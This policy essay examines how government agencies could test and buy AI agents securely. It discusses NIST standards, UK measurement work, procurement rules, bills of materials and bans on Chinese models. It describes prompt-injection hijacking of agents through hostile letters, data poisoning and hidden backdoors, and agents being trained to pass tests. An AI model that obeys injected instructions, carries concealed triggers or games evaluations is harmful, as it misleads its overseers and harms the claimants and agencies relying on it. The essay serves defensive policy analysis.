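A developer can fix the weaknesses that a laboratory finds in its system. The findings will help other buyers only if other laboratories can repeat the tests, a standard tells organisations when to use them, and contracts attach consequences to the results. In the United States, NIST writes the documents that tell organisations when to use such tests, and its work on AI agents is unfinished.

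### From a finding to a contract clause

In CAISI's hijacking tests, repeated attempts succeeded much more often than single ones. To turn that finding into a shared method, laboratories would have to agree on the number of attempts, who writes the attacks and what counts as a hijacked agent. They would then test the same agent separately and compare their figures. A standard could specify which systems need the test, and an agency's contract could specify how recent the result must be and what happens if the agent does badly. If the contract left out the details of the method and required only "testing against prompt injection", a vendor could make one attempt per task and report the lower success rate.

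Laboratories also need agreed names for attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST calls this document AI 100-2 and wants later standards to use its terms. Without shared terms, two laboratories could both report that they found no poisoning and mean different things. One might count only tampered training data as poisoning, while the other also counted false web pages that a chatbot looks up.

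On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on attacks on agents. A contract could cite an exact entry in its new index of these attacks. But a list of attacks can't determine how hard a laboratory should try each one or what failure rate an agency should accept.

Federal agencies choose their safeguards from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue known as SP 800-53. A companion document, SP 800-53A, gives assessors procedures for checking each safeguard. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the system, then record whether the system satisfies each part of the requirement.

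These checks suit conventional software better than agents. One safeguard in the catalogue requires a system to check that its inputs are valid, which for a web form might mean rejecting words in a date field. An agent's input could be a valid letter that also contains a hostile instruction. A vendor could therefore pass the check with an agent that anyone could hijack this way. FDD wants SP 800-53A to include procedures for agents. It also sees gaps in the catalogue itself, which relies on logs to tie each action to a particular user. That is difficult when agents create other agents.

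NIST is adapting the catalogue through control overlays, each a selection of safeguards tailored to one type of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The wording of the title follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents, as summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

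NIST had hoped to publish the first draft overlay in late 2025. In January 2026 it released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), but this is only an annotated outline and covers only predictive AI. The project page listed nothing more advanced when NIST last updated it in October. FDD points out that agencies are already using agents and wants interim guidance for them.

| NIST document | Purpose | State in early December 2026 |
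|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | Names and classifies attacks | 2025 edition final, draft successor open for comment until 18 December |
| SP 800-53 | Lists safeguards | In use, with gaps for agents |
| SP 800-53A | Tells assessors how to check safeguards | In use, FDD asked for agent procedures in March |
| Control overlays | Adapt the safeguards to AI | Concept paper and one annotated outline |

### The UK Centre for AI Measurement

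Britain has given some of the work on shared methods to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), its national measurement institute. The government announced the Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026, and NPL scheduled the centre's official launch for 10 November. UKTN's *National Physical Laboratory to establish £10m AI measurement centre* (2026) puts the public funding at £10.5 million. The contract notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, covers four years from April 2026, so the funding averages about £2.6 million a year.

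NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes three areas of work: the science of measuring AI, help for companies that want to try new assurance methods, and coordination between the organisations involved. The centre will work on how to define what a test measures and calculate the uncertainty in its results. The launch programme included talks on turning general frameworks into measurement protocols and a panel with a deputy director of AISI.

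If one laboratory reports that attacks on an agent succeed 2.0% of the time and another reports 2.6% for a different agent, an agency buying one of them needs to know whether the difference comes from the agents or the laboratories. The centre could find out by having several laboratories test the same agent repeatedly.

NPL's descriptions of the centre do not mention backdoors or poisoning, and they present it as developing methods rather than approving products. Its methods will probably help first with manipulation, where laboratories already have results they can count.

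### Current purchasing rules

American purchasing rules already require some testing but contain little about attackers. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued M-25-21, a memo on federal use of AI that requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, which would include many decisions about benefits.

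If an agency can't access the code, model or data, the memo directs it to test in other ways, such as sending queries and observing the answers. Such black-box testing would probably miss a backdoor. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, applies the same practices to contracts. Neither memo sets a minimum number of test attacks or requires a search for tampering. NIST's standard sets of security controls from SP 800-53 include penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but only for systems in the highest of three risk categories.

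The defence act for fiscal year 2026 goes further. It told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI contractors that covers data poisoning and tampering, and to add it to the department's purchasing rules. Mahmood criticised this framework for having no deadline. The act also gave a Pentagon team until June 2027 to develop a common way of assessing AI models, including their security. A laboratory's results could eventually help decide which models the armed forces use, but the assessment method isn't due for another six months.

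The next defence act could add to this. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version the House passed with the one a Senate committee approved. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement does not mention AI. A separate bill would impose reporting requirements on the Pentagon's large AI contractors and give them voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The reports could alert the Pentagon to problems in models it already uses, but contractors could ignore the guidance.

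The UK is more specific about updates. Its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, says that developers shall test models before release, treat a major update as a new version, and test again. It also recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The code is voluntary, but a buyer can make it binding by putting it in a contract. (The security requirements in the EU's AI Act will be compulsory for high-risk systems, but not before December 2027.)

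### Retesting after updates

FDD wants agencies to retest agents after significant model updates and configuration changes. A vendor facing an expensive retest has a reason to claim that no update is significant, so the contract should list which changes require which tests.

New weights can change any behaviour, so they should lead to a full retest. A new tool or permission would mainly require checks of what a hijacked agent could do with it, and a new filter would mainly require another round of prompt injection tests. Fingerprints of the weights would settle whether they had changed, provided the agency could see the fingerprint of the model it was actually using.

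A strict rule could also delay security fixes. If a vendor repairs a weakness that criminals are already exploiting, the agency shouldn't have to use the old version for weeks while a laboratory tests the new one. It could install the fix immediately and suspend the agent's riskiest permissions.

### An AI bill of materials

FDD also wants every agency to require an AI bill of materials before buying an AI product. Software buyers already use similar lists of components. The AI version would record where the training data came from, which earlier models the product is based on, and which other companies contributed parts.

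Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in a popular downloadable model. An agency with 200 AI products could find the affected ones the same day if it had lists of the models each product uses. Without those lists, it would have to ask 200 suppliers, some of whom wouldn't know whether their products used the model.

The list can't show that a component is clean, though. An entry in a frontier model's list might be "web pages collected in 2025", which covers billions of pages and would not reveal 250 poisoned ones. Suppliers who build on a closed commercial model may not know even that much, and a dishonest supplier could leave out an embarrassing component. Agencies should therefore use these lists mainly to trace known problems.

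### Integrity standards

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing tampering, with levels matching SL3, SL4 and SL5. NIST would start with SL3 and write the SL5 standard last, once the necessary technology was ready. The standards would cover the preventive measures Banerjee and Aarne recommend for the development stage, and monitoring for disloyal staff.

After release, the developer would regularly check the fingerprint of the weights in use. It would also give customers attestation, or proof of which model version and system prompt are producing the answers. Attestation would help an agency that uses a model over the internet and can't inspect the weights itself, but it would not reveal a backdoor already in the approved version.

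An agency could ask for SL3 protections on an agent that books travel and SL4 on one that reads intelligence reports. Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary standards because companies can match their protections to their risks. The government can still use the standards as benchmarks when it buys, and if a large federal contract depends on meeting a benchmark, a company that needs the contract has little choice but to meet it.

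These levels describe how well a developer defends itself. An agent from a company with excellent security may still follow instructions in a stranger's email, so the agency would need product tests as well.

### Excluding models by origin

A government could skip much of this testing and refuse models from countries it distrusts. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a report on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, among the models' American users.

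The best argument for excluding Chinese models regardless of test results is that testing can't rule out hidden behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report states that the models' security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A Chinese intelligence service that wanted to plant a backdoor would presumably make it hard to find, and a negative test would then give false reassurance. An agency with a good alternative loses little by avoiding that risk.

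The chairmen also argue that waiting is expensive. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to have it removed.

This comparison is only partly convincing. Engineers had to visit sites and replace physical equipment, whereas a company that sends simple requests to a model can often switch to another in a few days. Switching is harder if the company has fine-tuned the model on its own data and built products around how it behaves. A model's maker also can't remotely alter weights that a company has downloaded, as an equipment supplier might alter its equipment through a software update, although any backdoor would already be in the weights at download.

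Advocates of testing can reply that origin is a poor guide to tampering. American developers also train on the public web, where foreign governments can plant material, and they employ people whom foreign governments can bribe. A ban on Chinese models would do nothing about either. It would also be hard to apply to an American product built by retraining a Chinese model, unless the supplier disclosed this. The chairmen themselves found much of the use of Chinese models hard to track, so even a ban would need something like FDD's bill of materials.

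Bans also have drawbacks. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen acknowledged that these models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation. They are also easier to examine than closed American models, because any laboratory can download the weights.

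In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that, in its tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. In one set of tests, mentioning Tibet raised the share of answers with serious flaws from 19% to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. Excluding the model would have avoided the problem without revealing it. A general coding benchmark would probably have missed it as well, and the testers found it because they suspected political subjects might matter.

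Some policies fall between a ban and open competition. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its own systems, with some exceptions. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones without excluding them from the market.

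Exclusion makes the most sense for weapons, intelligence and other systems where one successful backdoor could be disastrous. Tests and tight permissions should be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. In either case, an agency that bought an American model instead would still have to test it.

### Reading a laboratory's report

Suppose a benefits agency wants an agent to read claimants' letters and medical records, summarise each case and update the case record. A small supplier has built the agent on a large developer's model. The agency receives a laboratory report with these entries, all of them invented:

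| Entry | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Agent release 3.2, the underlying model's version and fingerprint, the system prompt, tools, permissions and filters |
| Access | The customer's interface, with the filters on and off. No access to weights or training data |
| Attacks tried | Hidden instructions in 300 letters, with up to 10 attempts each. False medical claims in another 100. Direct orders to take forbidden actions |
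| Who tried them | Four experienced testers, working for three weeks |
| Results | The agent wrongly changed the record in 6 of the 300 cases and sent a file to a stranger in none. It repeated 35 of the 100 false claims as fact. The software blocked every forbidden payment |
| Limits | Letters in English only, no search for unusual triggers |
| Events that void the report | Any change to the listed version, a failed fingerprint check, or the passing of six months |

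The Institute for Progress proposed a test bed whose "report card" would give the testers' reasons for choosing their methods as well as their findings. Here, the testers might explain that they made 10 attempts instead of one because strangers can write to the agency as often as they like.

The agent wrongly changed the record in 2% of the cases. If 50 people a month tried as hard as the testers, about one a month would succeed. No files leaked in 300 attempts, which shows with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%, but only for letters like the laboratory's. The entry on access matters just as much. The laboratory did not examine the weights or search for unusual triggers, so its report provides almost no evidence about backdoors.

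The agency should decide which test results it can tolerate before it opens the report, because managers who already want the product will find reasons to excuse bad ones. The agency then has three choices.

Accepting the agent as tested seems unwise here, because a false entry could stop somebody's payments. It could be reasonable if a wrong entry were harmless and easy to reverse.

The agency could restrict the agent by removing its power to change records or send email and having a caseworker approve every update. This would stop a hijacked agent from acting alone, but the agent could still repeat the false medical statements without breaking any rule, so caseworkers would have to read the original documents before refusing a claim. The agency might save less time than it hoped, but this is probably the right choice for the agent in the example.

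Random checks would help catch problems that the laboratory could not test for. Suppose a backdoor made the agent leave out favourable evidence about 20 particular claimants each month. If staff compared a random 5% of summaries with the original files, they would have a 36% chance of missing all 20 in the first month. The chance of missing every affected summary over three months would be about 5%. Staff would still have to recognise a pattern in what might look like ordinary mistakes.

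Finally, the agency should reject the agent if the supplier can't identify the version on sale or won't give notice of updates, or if the agent fails the test of forbidden payments. It should also reject the agent for use with files where a single leak could be fatal, such as the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, because the report doesn't rule out a leak rate of nearly 1%.

Before a federal agency puts a system into use, a senior official has to accept the remaining risk and can attach conditions. Laboratory staff supply evidence for that decision, but they don't know how much harm a wrong summary would do or how many caseworkers are available to check it.

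### Objections to relying on test results

Suppliers will train for any test that decides a contract. An agent could learn to resist the 300 letters used in a test and still fail on a new one. Suppliers can read public procedures such as those in SP 800-53A, so a standard should specify how laboratories create attacks without disclosing the attacks. The tailored tests that the Institute for Progress prefers would also make cheating harder, but an agency comparing two bids needs some tests in common. A laboratory could test both agents with the same secret attacks, then add others designed for each product.

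Updates are harder to deal with. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 about two months after Opus 5, so a laboratory that spent two months testing Opus 5 would have finished at about the time Opus 5.5 came out. The newer version may resist prompt injection better, so keeping the tested one isn't necessarily safer. An agency could rerun the old attacks automatically overnight, use the new version with fewer permissions if the results were no worse, and restore the permissions after the laboratory had tested it with new attacks.

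A favourable report may also make managers careless if they remember that the agent "passed" but forget that the laboratory tested only English letters. Putting the restrictions on the first page would help a little. FDD suggests a better starting point, a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory in which engineers first list the outcomes they can't accept and then design the system to make those outcomes impossible. FDD thinks most agent failures occur because somebody gave the agent authority it should never have had. An agency that begins with this method would suffer less harm if a test result turned out to be wrong, though FDD admits that it would still need to monitor for dangers nobody listed.

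Cost is the strongest practical objection, because testing costs don't fall in proportion to a supplier's size. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level of its general cybersecurity scheme for contractors would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Either amount is more than 10% of a $1 million contract but only about 0.2% of a $50 million one. AI tests would need to be repeated more often, and the cost could leave the market to the few companies that can afford them.

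Banerjee and Aarne would apply their requirements only to frontier developers, which spares small developers the expense but leaves out the weaker models that agencies also buy. Sharing test results would be a better way to save money. If 20 suppliers build on the same model, a laboratory could test that model once and then examine only the prompts, tools and permissions each supplier has added.

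The agency could also pay for the test. This would cost taxpayers more at first, but small suppliers could still compete, and the agency rather than the supplier would choose the laboratory.
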